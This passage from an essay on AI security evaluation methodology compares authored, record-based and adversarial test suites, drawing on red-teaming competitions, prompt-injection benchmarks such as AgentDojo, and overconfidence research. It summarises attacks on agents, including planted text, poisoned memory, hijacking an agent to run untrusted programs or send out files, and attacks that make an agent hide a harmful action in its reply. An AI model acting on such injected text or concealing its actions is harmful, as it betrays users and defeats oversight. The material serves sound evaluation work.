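Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by that category's prevalence in real use. This is in effect the attack-mix formula with recorded frequencies as the weights. Their example takes refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. The prevalences come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations whose users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to share their transcripts. The figures below are for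 GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with the last column converted to a count.

| Category | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 81.1% | 0.05% | 9 |
| Hate and toxicity | 68.2% | 0.14% | 45 |
| Violence and extremism | 48.9% | 0.79% | 404 |
| Sexual content | 50.0% | 5.93% | 2,965 |

The model refuses requests about violence and requests for sexual content at almost the same rate, but the expected number of failures is about seven times higher for sexual content because those requests are more common. Yu and colleagues write that their calculation preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but the ranking can change when categories are added together. With the four categories weighted equally, Claude 3 Opus fails on 14.9% of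 requests and the smaller Llama 3 model on 17.1%. With the categories weighted by prevalence, Opus fails on about 2,000 of every 100,000 queries and Llama on about 1,370, because Llama refuses more of the requests for sexual content.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and offer the calculation as an illustration, not a precise estimate. The calculation also assumes that a model refuses real users' requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts in the same category. A count of failures also doesn't measure harm. Self-harm has the smallest number in the table, but a single failure there may lead to a death. In a second illustration, about copyright, Yu and colleagues therefore also multiply by the severity of each failure.

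### What the records leave out

Prevalence figures are only as accurate as the detection they rely on. Suppose a company's log contains 90 attacks of class A and 10 of class B, but the company detects 90% of class A attacks and only 10% of class B attacks. The true numbers are then 90/0.9 = 100 and 10/0.1 = 100, so the two classes are equally common.

Suppose the office agent fails against 5% of class A attacks and 45% of class B attacks. A suite drawn at random from the log would give a failure rate of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 45, or 9%, but the true rate is 25%. A log ten times as long would have the same 90:10 split and give the same wrong answer. The log underrepresents attacks that escape detection, which is dangerous because those may well be the ones that defenders handle worst.

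Anyone who knows the detection rates can correct the figure, but those rates are hard to learn because the undetected attacks are missing from the log. If the company knows only that it detects between 5% and 20% of class B attacks, there may be from 50 to 200 of them, and the agent's true failure rate lies between about 18% and 32%. The company could plant attacks and count how many its staff notice, but someone would have to choose which attacks to plant. If the company never detects a class of attack, the log contains no cases of it to scale up.

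Wang and colleagues found vulnerabilities missing from the OSS-Fuzz records they used to build CyberGym. Agents trying to reproduce recorded flaws sometimes produced inputs that also crashed the repaired program. Of 759 such inputs, 35 still crashed the latest version. After removing duplicates, the team confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had been present for at least 969 days on average. A separate open-ended search of 431 projects found 25 more. OSS-Fuzz tests this software continuously, so records of less closely watched systems are probably missing more flaws.

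Other cases are unavailable because they are confidential. A company that loses its salary file may prefer not to publish the details, so evaluators elsewhere cannot use them. OpenAI's exclusions also remove relevant cases. An assistant that reads a manager's mailbox and files would probably run on a corporate account or through another company's software, and Williams and colleagues sampled neither kind of traffic. Even a perfectly random sample of their records would be unlikely to include such an assistant.

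Records also lag behind new systems, and expert-written scenarios can help fill the gap. Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may not bring out the risks of a model's new abilities, and that their results are no evidence that the method would still work if those abilities suddenly expanded. They also warn that a sample can miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

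The last gap arises because published vulnerabilities and their repairs are on the internet, so a model may have seen the answer during training. Wang and colleagues looked for this by comparing success on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the earlier flaws and 5.6% of the later ones, while the other three models did slightly better on the later ones. None of the differences was statistically significant. But GPT-4.1 had only 142 later cases, so its true difference could be anywhere from roughly zero to 8 percentage points, and the test can't rule out a substantial effect. Rodriguez and colleagues avoided the problem by using challenges that Pattern Labs had never published.

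### Who chooses the database?

Defenders of authored suites can object that drawing scenarios from records still requires the author's judgement, just at an earlier stage. Somebody decided to use OSS-Fuzz rather than a list of web application flaws, to discard vague repair notes, and to exclude corporate accounts. Any of these choices can change a score as much as deciding which attacks to write.

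OpenAI has measured the effect of one such choice. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran the simulation on about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and compared the results with rates in live traffic. Most forecasts were of the right order of magnitude, but the errors for six categories linked to tool use and longer tasks were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat consists largely of short chats, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. Although it is a large record of real use, it would be mostly unsuitable for testing an office agent.

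The choice of source matters less for some comparisons. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their replies to WildChat prompts. For 11 of the models, they compared this ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that probe for serious misconduct. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Ordinary conversations may reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. If the latter is true, the agreement is little evidence about rare, serious failures.

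Advocates of using records can accept that selecting scenarios still takes judgement, but argue that other people can inspect and repeat that judgement. Nobody can rerun the thinking that led an expert to come up with five email attacks and no memory attacks. A critic who dislikes CyberGym's filters can apply different ones to the same source and see whether the results change. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they resampled their cases to balance the projects and crash types, and their conclusions held.

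This reply is strongest for public records. Even there, a second team that applied the same filters to the same incomplete log would get the same wrong attack mix. Outsiders cannot repeat a selection from private records such as Google's catalogue of misuse or OpenAI's traffic. Pattern Labs keeps its challenges secret so that they stay out of training data, which also prevents critics from examining them. Forecasts from public data can be less accurate, though. In tests by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. A developer that relies on private records could make its selection easier to check by publishing its rules, with the number of cases each one removed, and letting an outside auditor rerun them.

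## The case for letting outsiders and adaptive attackers find failures

Security researchers often argue that when the opponent chooses the attack, evaluators should look for the worst failures they can find and leave much of the search to people or programs that do not share their assumptions. Authored scenarios, taxonomies and records are instead ways of making a suite resemble the attacks a system will face. These researchers consider that the wrong goal because an attacker who finds a weak point will keep using it, however rarely it appears in anyone's records.

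### When the attacker chooses the mix

The office agent failed against 2% of email attacks, 10% of shared-document attacks and 60% of memory attacks, which gave an overall failure rate of 11% on the authors' mix and 38.4% in the field. But an attacker who knows these rates and can reach all three channels will attack the memory every time and succeed 60% of the time. That success rate is the same whether memory attacks make up 1% of the suite or 90%. If the suite contains none, however, the highest rate that evaluators can observe is 10%.

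In the earlier notation, a maximum replaces the weighted average, and the weights disappear:

worst-case rate = max p_k

*Position* (2024), a paper on defending classifiers against deliberately altered inputs, concludes that the worst case may be more realistic than the average in security, since an attacker "would likely continue to exploit any vulnerabilities". It calculates the worst case by taking the most damaging attack separately for each input, which gives a higher figure. If success through one channel is independent of success through the others, an attacker who tries each of the office agent's channels once has a 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.40, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once.

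Recorded attack frequencies are a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker will do, because they partly reflect the defences of the time. Suppose the developer repairs the memory and cuts its failure rate from 60% to 5%. If the mix of attacks seen in the field stayed the same, the overall failure rate would fall to 5.4%. But attackers who notice the repair will move to shared documents, where they still succeed 10% of the time.

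Leaving out a class of attacks can also reverse a ranking. In the first section's example, the second agent had failure rates of 10%, 15% and 30%, so its worst rate was half that of the first agent. Without memory attacks in the suite, the worst rates would be 10% for the first agent and 15% for the second, and a buyer would wrongly pick the first.

The worst case depends on what the attacker can reach. For someone who can only send email, the office agent's worst case is 2%, so the maximum has to be taken over only the classes that the threat model allows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues more generally that an evaluation's purpose should determine its method. For example, testing whether outsiders can fool a spam detector requires a very different method from testing the worst-case behaviour of a self-driving car's vision.

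Precision still depends on the number of trials in each class. Suppose a system fails against 10% of attacks in each of 25 classes, and evaluators run 15 trials per class. There is a 76% chance that at least one class will show four or more failures, an apparent rate of 27% or higher. Evaluators should therefore retest the worst class before reporting it.

### A public competition

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents for prizes totalling $171,800. The UK government's AI Security Institute was the main sponsor and helped judge. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

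The organisers wrote 44 settings, each with an agent, simulated tools, a harmful goal and criteria for success. The goals included leaking confidential data, pursuing a forbidden objective, producing banned content and taking banned actions. Participants either talked to the agent directly or planted text in material it would read. They did not know which of 22 models they faced, but they got immediate feedback and could adjust each attempt based on the last. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded. Attacks succeeded repeatedly against every model in every setting.

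Zou and colleagues built a benchmark from these successful attacks. They filtered the attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each pairing of setting and model, which left 4,700. They tested these on 19 models. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the settings after one attack per setting, and most did so in nearly all settings after ten.

High rates were to be expected, since every attack in the benchmark had already beaten at least one model. It is more informative that the attacks also worked well on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. This suggests weaknesses that many models of that period shared. (All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current systems.)

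The competition also showed that worst-case measures, which record whether an attack exists, cannot help a buyer choose between models if every model fails in every setting. The models still differed in how much effort they took to break. Gray Swan (2025) reported that attacks succeeded in 1.47% of chats with the most resistant model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 6.49% of chats with the least resistant, Llama 3.3 70B.

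*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that security evaluations must keep changing because real attackers keep finding new methods and tailor them to the target. Some developers now include competitions in their own testing. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a public bug bounty with Gray Swan among the outside evaluations before release.

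### An attacker that learns from each refusal

An outside attacker can also be a program. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) uses 21 scenarios for evaluation and ten others for development. In each, a language model attacks an agent for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees the agent's earlier replies and the scorer's feedback, while the agent starts afresh each round.

In the main experiment, three models took turns as attacker and defender in 945 battles. The first round is the closest match to a suite that tries each fixed attack once, and in that round attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against any defender. By the fifteenth round, they had succeeded in 7.9% of battles against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra attempts alone do not explain the increase. On three scenarios, attackers that could see their own history won 13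 of 36 battles, while attackers with the same 15 attempts but no history won none.

The scenario results allow a comparison between the average and the worst case on real data. Each scenario had 15 battles per defender.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 21 scenarios | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |
| Highest rate in any scenario | 60% | 87% | 60% |
| Highest rate without the support-ticket scenario | 60% | 47% | 60% |

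GPT-5.4 has the worst maximum of the three, but the best if one scenario is removed. In that scenario, an agent drafts replies to support tickets and fails if a certain referral code appears in any draft, even the reply to the attacker's own ticket. A stricter definition of failure might well have produced fewer failures. One loose definition can entirely determine a maximum, though it has less effect on an average over 21 scenarios.

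Other peaks held up in larger samples. In a scenario about protecting a previous user's password, attacks succeeded against Opus in 30 of 60 battles and against Gemini in 3. In a scenario where an author forges higher review scores for a paper, attacks succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 and against Opus in none. The two models' averages do not show how differently an attacker who can choose the task would treat them.

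Jain and colleagues also ran an open competition in March and April 2026. Participants submitted 21 attacking programs and 20 defending programs, all using the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Participants could practise on the ten development scenarios, and the organisers scored the programs on the 21 scenarios they had held back. Attackers won about 20% of the 17,584 battles that had no technical failures on the defending side. Success rates varied by 26.5 percentage points between defending programs and by 23.3 points between attacking programs, so the choice of attacker affected the results almost as much as the choice of defence.

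To see how hard the scenarios were, the organisers ran their own basic attacker against a basic defender 50 times per scenario. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios, between 22% and 48% in five, and less than 20% in nine, including three with no successes. This spread is useful for comparing strong and weak defences, but it came partly from how the authors selected and revised the scenarios. They reviewed ideas generated by GPT-4o-mini, then ran GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini against each other and used the results to revise the scenarios, aiming for attacks to succeed 30% to 70% of the time when both sides used the same model.

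Jain and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating on GPT-family models "may influence which weaknesses are represented". If a scenario targeted a weakness that GPT models lack, it could have looked too hard, and they might have changed or dropped it. AgentRedBench's pilot filter caused a worse form of the same problem.

Jain and colleagues also compared 250 of their attack texts with samples from six existing collections. They converted each text into a list of numbers and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity to each collection was between 0.02 and 0.14. The attacks were therefore worded differently from those in the collections, but Jain and colleagues do not present this as a measure of coverage. The same trick will be worded differently in an invoice and in a book review. The texts also came from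 attackers' opening rounds, which won only 3 of the 945 battles in the main experiment, so the comparison is of little use for judging the attacks that worked.

### What the organisers still decide

Outsiders write the attacks, but organisers set most of the other conditions. In one setting from the 2025 competition, participants could write only the description of a local event that a calendar agent would read, and they succeeded only if the agent deleted the user's calendar. If a competition on the office agent allowed attacks only through emails and documents, even 2,000 skilled participants could not discover how badly the agent handles false notes in its memory. Such a competition mostly explores what Yu and colleagues called known unknowns.

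Organisers also decide what attackers may know and do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, but the agent took only one turn afterwards, so they could not build up an attack gradually. Organisers also choose whether the defending agent remembers earlier rounds. In a test by Jain and colleagues on three scenarios, letting it remember them cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 57.4% to 31.5%.

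The rules for counting an attack as successful can change how far apart two models appear. In most scenarios of the 2026 competition, an attack had to cause a harmful action and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment rule in about 53% of those, so 8.5% of attacks succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5's reply met the rule in only 23.7% of such cases, and 0.5% of attacks succeeded. Attacks therefore succeeded about 17 times as often against Gemini as against Opus. Without the concealment rule, the ratio would have been roughly eight.

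Participants also look for weaknesses in the rules. One goal in 2025 was to make an agent write French against its instructions, and a participant had it repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. Another goal was to make a sales agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. A participant persuaded the agent that the product was ten times as concentrated, so that ten times the price seemed fair. The automated judges accepted both attacks. Participants could appeal when a judge rejected an attack, but they had no reason to report one that it had wrongly accepted, so appeals mostly corrected wrongful rejections.

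Prizes affect what people look for. The top five participants in 2025 each finished with 924 unique successes, which is exactly 44 settings times 21 models, so they had probably broken every pairing that counted. This scoring rewarded breadth and gave nobody a reason to search for the most damaging failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which re-tested published defences, the organisers of a human competition paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which need not be the most harmful or reliable one.

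### Why a search does not give a frequency

Participants wrote each of the 1.8 million attempts in response to earlier ones, abandoning ideas that failed and reusing ideas that worked. Despite its size, the collection is therefore not a sample of attacks in the field, and the proportion of successes depends on the participants' habits as well as on the agent's weaknesses.

The success rate also depends on what the organisers count. Dziemian and colleagues distinguish an attempt, in which a participant tries an attack and reads the response, from a submission, which the participant sends for judging. Their 8,648 successes amount to 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The 2025 paper has a similar, unexplained discrepancy. Its totals imply a success rate of 3.4%, but its table of results by type of goal gives an average of 12.7%.

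Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation. But their success rates include thousands of failed experiments, which a well-prepared attacker would not repeat. When the team re-ran a selection of attacks that had succeeded against at least one model, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.5% of attempts in the competition. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 2.5% and 0.5%.

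A few people can account for much of what a search finds. In 2025, the top ten of nearly 2,000 participants had 8,955 unique successes, about 14% of the total. In 2026, one participant contributed all 63 versions of an attack template that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that participant, the organisers might not have learned of the weakness.

Automated attackers differ in skill too. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, Opus 4.6 won 53 of its 315 battles as an attacker and GPT-5.4 won 17, with the same scenarios and number of rounds. Gemini and GPT-5.4 looked equally vulnerable when GPT-5.4 attacked, each losing 6.7% of battles, but when Gemini attacked, Gemini lost 22.9% and GPT-5.4 still lost 6.7%. Some of these differences may be chance, since each percentage comes from 105 battles. An attacking model's training may also make it refuse to write certain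 attacks.

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety for the same reason. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that successful inputs may still exist when an attack fails to find them. Using several attackers helps, but *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that current combinations of attacks on classifiers still leave "an unknown gap to worst-case performance". In Jain and colleagues' experiment, all three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though they needed three times as many battles. The number of successes was still rising when the experiment stopped, from 85 by the tenth round to 108 by the fifteenth.

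A competition's ranking of models may be more reliable than the attack success rates it measures. Dziemian and colleagues found that most models faced 130 to 160 different participants, and that the ranking remained largely stable throughout. They found no clear relation between the number of attackers a model faced and the attack success rate against it. This is reasonable evidence that some models resisted this group of attackers better than others, though a group with different skills could still produce a different ranking.

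### Ordinary users and unskilled attackers

Many failures do not involve an opponent who searches for the weakest point. Some have no attacker at all, such as the "calculator hacking" that OpenAI tracked. Others come from people who send the same crude attack to thousands of targets and never learn which are vulnerable. The number of these failures depends on how often each situation occurs, so a worst-case figure can misdirect effort. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, draw a similar distinction for classifiers between whether any nearby input causes an error and what fraction of nearby inputs do.

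Suppose the office agent receives 10,000 crude attacks by email in a year and five skilled attacks on its memory. If 2% of the email attacks and 60% of the memory attacks succeed, it fails 200 times through email and three times through memory. A developer who looked only at the failure rates would repair the memory first, even though halving the email failure rate would prevent 100 incidents and a perfect defence of the memory would prevent only three.

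That could still be the right decision if skilled attackers do much more damage. If each successful memory attack costs the company 100 times as much as a successful email attack, the three memory failures cost more than the 200 email failures. The company then needs to estimate both frequency and harm, and a competition doesn't measure either.

Defenders of the worst-case approach can reply that failures that are rare today may become common, because unskilled attackers can copy skilled ones. The template that worked in 21 scenarios needed only small changes from one to the next. If 500 people copied the attack on the office agent's memory, it would cause about 300 failures a year instead of three. The right weight for the worst case therefore depends partly on how easily an attack method spreads. Zou and colleagues planned a private leaderboard for their benchmark, partly to prevent misuse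 of the attacks.

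## How much the choice of scenarios changes the result

The four approaches disagree mainly about how much the choice of scenarios matters. A team that writes its own attacks can tolerate an uneven sample if other sensible choices would have produced nearly the same score. The example of the invented agents, whose ranking depended on the attack mix, shows only that the choice can matter. The DARPA figures, in which the same detector could score 66% or 93%, also depend on a guess about how common probes are. A better test would keep the system fixed and change only the test items. Psychologists have done this with people, in subject areas where a complete list of possible questions exists.

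### Sampling situations as well as people

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley in the 1940s and 1950s, thought that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. He called this *representative design*. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe how he tried it in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* An experimenter interrupted a graduate student at random intervals during her day, on the street, on campus and at home, rather than having her compare white squares in a dark vision laboratory. Each time, she named the object most conspicuous to her and estimated its size.

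Laboratory psychologists preferred *systematic design*, in which they varied one or two factors and controlled the rest. Brunswik objected that this breaks up combinations of factors that people encounter in ordinary life and rely on when they judge. A grid that crosses every attack class with every setting is also a systematic design. Brunswik also accused psychologists of a "double standard" because they worried about whether their results would hold for other people but rarely about whether they would hold for other situations. The same complaint applies to a benchmark that tests a dozen models on scenarios from a single team.

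Brunswik had a theory that sampling situations would change results, but no evidence for it, and some of the later evidence is mixed. In a 1978 study that Hoffrage and Hertwig review, Phelps and Shanteau asked livestock experts to judge the breeding quality of pigs. The experts seemed to use nine to eleven features when they read descriptions of hypothetical pigs, but fewer than three when they looked at photographs of eight pigs. Part of this difference may be statistical, since eight pigs are too few to reveal the influence of eleven features. Some similar studies also found that the choice of cases changed how people appeared to judge, while others found no difference.

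### Chosen questions and random questions

Research on overconfidence provides a more direct test. In a typical experiment, people answer two-choice questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). They are overconfident if their average confidence exceeds the percentage they get right. By 1991, many experiments had found overconfidence, and psychologists widely regarded it as a flaw in human reasoning.

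Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that the choice of questions made people appear overconfident. They argued that people judge by cues that usually work. For example, a West German city with a team in the top football league was larger than a city without one in 91% of such pairs. Someone who relies on this cue and is 91% confident will be right about 91% of the time on a random set of these pairs. But if an experimenter who likes surprising questions makes half of the pairs exceptions, the same person will get 50% right and appear overconfident by 41 points, although their knowledge and reasoning haven't changed.

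To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. One set had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. For the other, the experimenters listed all 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random, and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs.

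| | Chosen questions | Random city pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Correct answers | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Overconfidence | 13.8 points | −0.9 points |

Confidence was similar on both sets, but accuracy differed by almost 19 points. Warning half of the students about overconfidence made no detectable difference, and offering half of them a chance to win a prize if anything made them slightly more overconfident. The choice of questions therefore had a much larger effect than either the warning or the prize.

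The result held up in a second experiment with 97 new students and a new random sample of 21 cities. Overconfidence was 14 to 16 points on the chosen questions and 2 to 4 points on the random ones, depending on the response scale. A 1994 study by Peter Juslin also found a bias close to zero with random questions.

The choice of questions also affects hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after learning an answer that one would have known it. Hoffrage and Hertwig report that in a 1997 experiment by Winman, the bias appeared on 42% of chosen questions and 29% of questions about randomly drawn countries. With the chosen questions, 14 of 20 participants claimed more accuracy in hindsight than people had shown in foresight, compared with 3 of 20 with the random ones.

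### Is it selection or difficulty?

Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the chosen questions were harder. Researchers already knew that overconfidence tends to be greater on hard questions, so a set with 53% correct answers would produce more overconfidence than a set with 72%, however the experimenters had picked the questions. Griffin and Tversky used three sets of questions about US states, on which people got 68%, 51% and 49% right, and found overconfidence again.

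Gigerenzer and colleagues had tried to rule out a different explanation, that cities are an unusual subject. They picked 50 city questions that matched the general-knowledge questions in difficulty, and overconfidence returned. This shows the subject was not responsible, but it doesn't answer Griffin and Tversky, because picking city pairs that many students got wrong makes the set both selected and hard.

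In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) tried to separate the two explanations by reviewing 95 sets of chosen questions and 35 sets of random ones. Average confidence was 73% for both. People answered 64% of the chosen questions correctly and 72% of the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points on the chosen sets and 1 point on the random sets. They then compared only hard sets, matched so that people averaged 65% correct in each group. Overconfidence was 10 points on the chosen sets and 5 on the random ones, each with a margin of error of 2 points.

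Selection therefore still made a difference at equal difficulty, but a smaller one, and some overconfidence remained on hard random questions. This fits Harvey (1997), who concluded that some overconfidence remains when experimenters use representative questions. The comparison is limited because the studies differed in many other ways. The reviewers also counted a set as chosen unless the study explicitly described a random draw. Some of those sets may have been close to random, which would make the effect of selection look smaller than it is.

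Juslin and colleagues also argued that much of the link between difficulty and overconfidence is an artefact of measurement. On a scale that starts at 50%, for instance, someone who is purely guessing can misstate their confidence only by going too high. In 17 of their own random sets, the link was weak and no longer statistically significant after they corrected for this and a related statistical problem. They warned that each correction depends on assumptions and that errors could accumulate.

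The dispute matters less to someone building a test suite than to psychologists, who want to know whether people are overconfident by nature. A suite's score corresponds to the percentage of correct answers, and both sides agree that people got far fewer of the chosen questions right. If authors tend to choose hard or surprising cases, their choice changes the score partly through difficulty. Correcting for difficulty would remove part of the effect the evaluator is trying to measure.

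The effect will not be the same size for attacks on software as for quiz questions, and it may not go in the same direction. A psychologist who looks for interesting questions makes a quiz too hard, but a security team that overlooks memory attacks makes a suite too easy.

### Random samples from two lists

Even randomly chosen questions can give different results, depending on where the experimenter cuts off the list they are drawn from. Hoffrage and Hertwig report an experiment in which Austrian students judged which of two US cities was larger. Ten students received random pairs from cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants, and another ten received random pairs from those with more than 400,000.

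| | Cities over 200,000 | Cities over 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Correct answers | 72.3% | 61.5% |
| Overconfidence | −1.6 points | 12.1 points |

The gap in overconfidence is almost as large as the gap between chosen and random questions in the first Konstanz experiment. One reason is that the students could often judge by whether they had heard of a city. When they recognised only one city in a pair, it was the larger one 77.4% of the time on the longer list but 69.3% on the shorter list. They recognised a greater share of the cities on the shorter list, so they felt surer there even though recognition was a less reliable guide.

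Groups of ten are small, but another 40 students showed the same pattern on questions that the experimenters had arranged to make recognition useful either often or rarely. Overconfidence was 9 to 10 points on the shorter list and close to zero on the longer one.

Neither list is the correct one. An evaluator who samples recorded attacks has to make a similar choice, perhaps between all reported incidents and only those that caused a loss. Koriat (2018) adds that even a faithful sample can cause errors, because reality may be biased with respect to the question under study.

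### New attacks and new tasks for an AI agent

Nobody has a complete list of attacks on AI agents, so the psychologists' experiment has no exact counterpart in security. Evaluators can still change part of a suite and keep the rest. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, did this in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* used AgentDojo, a framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that tests resistance to prompt injection in a simulated office workspace, travel service, bank and Slack, the messaging service. The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

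CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks specifically for this model, developing them on a random subset of the user tasks in the office workspace and testing them on held-out tasks. The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so their success did not depend on details of the workspace.

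This very large change mostly reflects the attackers' skill, because the hostile text improved while the agent and the kind of work it was doing stayed the same. A suite with the right attack classes and weights would still have produced the 11% figure if it had contained only the weaker attacks.

CAISI also added new harms for the attacker to pursue: getting the agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address, send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, or send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI says it could frequently get the agent to do these things. AgentDojo had not covered them, so its old score gave no evidence about them. But this is not a controlled comparison like the one between 11% and 81%, because CAISI did not report how much the score changed when it added the new harms and kept the attack text the same.

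Separating the two effects takes four measurements. Suppose a team obtains the following attack success rates (the numbers are invented).

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old attack text | 10% | 20% |
| New attack text | 80% | 60% |

The new attack text raises the rate by 70 points on the old tasks and by 40 on the new ones. The new tasks have a much smaller effect, raising the rate by 10 points with the old text and lowering it by 20 with the new text. A team that changed the tasks and the attack text together would see only that the rate rose from 10% to 60%, and might wrongly credit the new tasks.

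The same confusion can affect tests of defences. When *The Attacker Moves Second* re-tested published defences against attackers who adapted to them, the defences did much worse than in their original evaluations. Results can also depend on which model was used to develop the attacks. In its later analysis of a public competition, CAISI found that attacks developed against more robust models were likely to work on less robust ones, but not the reverse. A team that develops its attacks on a weak model may therefore make more robust models look safer than they are.

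In CAISI's results, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five harms. The success rate was high for running a malicious program and low for stealing and deleting the user's largest files. With only five harms, leaving one out could change the average to anything between 46% and 71%, depending on that harm's success rate.

CAISI then tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose to 80%. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of working on each try, nearly all of them would have worked at least once, and the average would have been close to 100%. So the attacks must have differed widely, with some working on most tries and others almost never. When scenarios differ this much, repeating them cannot make up for having few of them.

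### Scenarios as a random factor

Herbert Clark made a similar point about language experiments in 1973. If an experimenter tests many people on 20 words, the result may hold only for those words, so the analysis should treat the words as a sample too. The words are a *random factor* if the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about other words, and a *fixed factor* otherwise. Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the argument to social psychology in 2012.

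NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across similar questions. The same distinction applies to scenarios. If a claim extends beyond the scenarios in the suite, the analysis has to treat scenarios as a random factor.

Suppose a suite has *n* scenarios and the evaluator runs each one *m* times. Let σ_b² be the variance between scenarios, which measures how much their true failure rates differ. Let σ_w² be the variance within a scenario, which measures how much the outcome changes from run to run. Then

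variance of the average = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

More repeats reduce only the second term. The first term shrinks only if the evaluator adds scenarios.

For example, a suite might have 20 scenarios with 50 runs each, a between-scenario variance of 0.09 and a within-scenario variance of 0.12. The variance of the average is then 0.09/20 + 0.12/1,000, or 0.00462. Its square root, the standard error, is 6.8 percentage points. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 runs as independent would add the two variances and divide by 1,000, which gives a standard error of only 1.4 points.

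If the agent fails in 30% of the 1,000 runs, mistakenly treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 27% to 33%. The correct interval is about 17% to 43%, because the 1,000 runs provide only as much information about the wider set of scenarios as roughly 45 independent runs would.

Other ways of dividing the work give very different results.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
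|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 10.2 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 6.8 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 6.7 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |

Running each of the 20 scenarios 1,000 times instead of 50 reduces the standard error by a tenth of a point. Spreading the original total of 1,000 runs over 200 scenarios instead reduces it by almost two thirds. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how reliably a particular attack works.

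To estimate the standard error from real data, the evaluator averages the runs within each scenario, then divides the standard deviation of those 20 averages by the square root of 20. This works only if the scenarios are independent. If the 20 scenarios are variations on four settings, and results differ only between settings, the effective sample size is 4 and the standard error is about 15 points.

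Comparisons between systems can be more precise when they use the same scenarios, because a scenario that is hard for one agent is often hard for another. Suppose two agents face the same 20 scenarios, 50 times each, and the difference between their failure rates has a variance of 0.02 across scenarios. The standard error of the average difference is then about 3.5 percentage points, compared with about 9.6 if each agent had faced its own 20 scenarios. Sharing scenarios helps less when the agents have different weaknesses, as Opus and Gemini did in the password and forged-review scenarios of Jain and colleagues.

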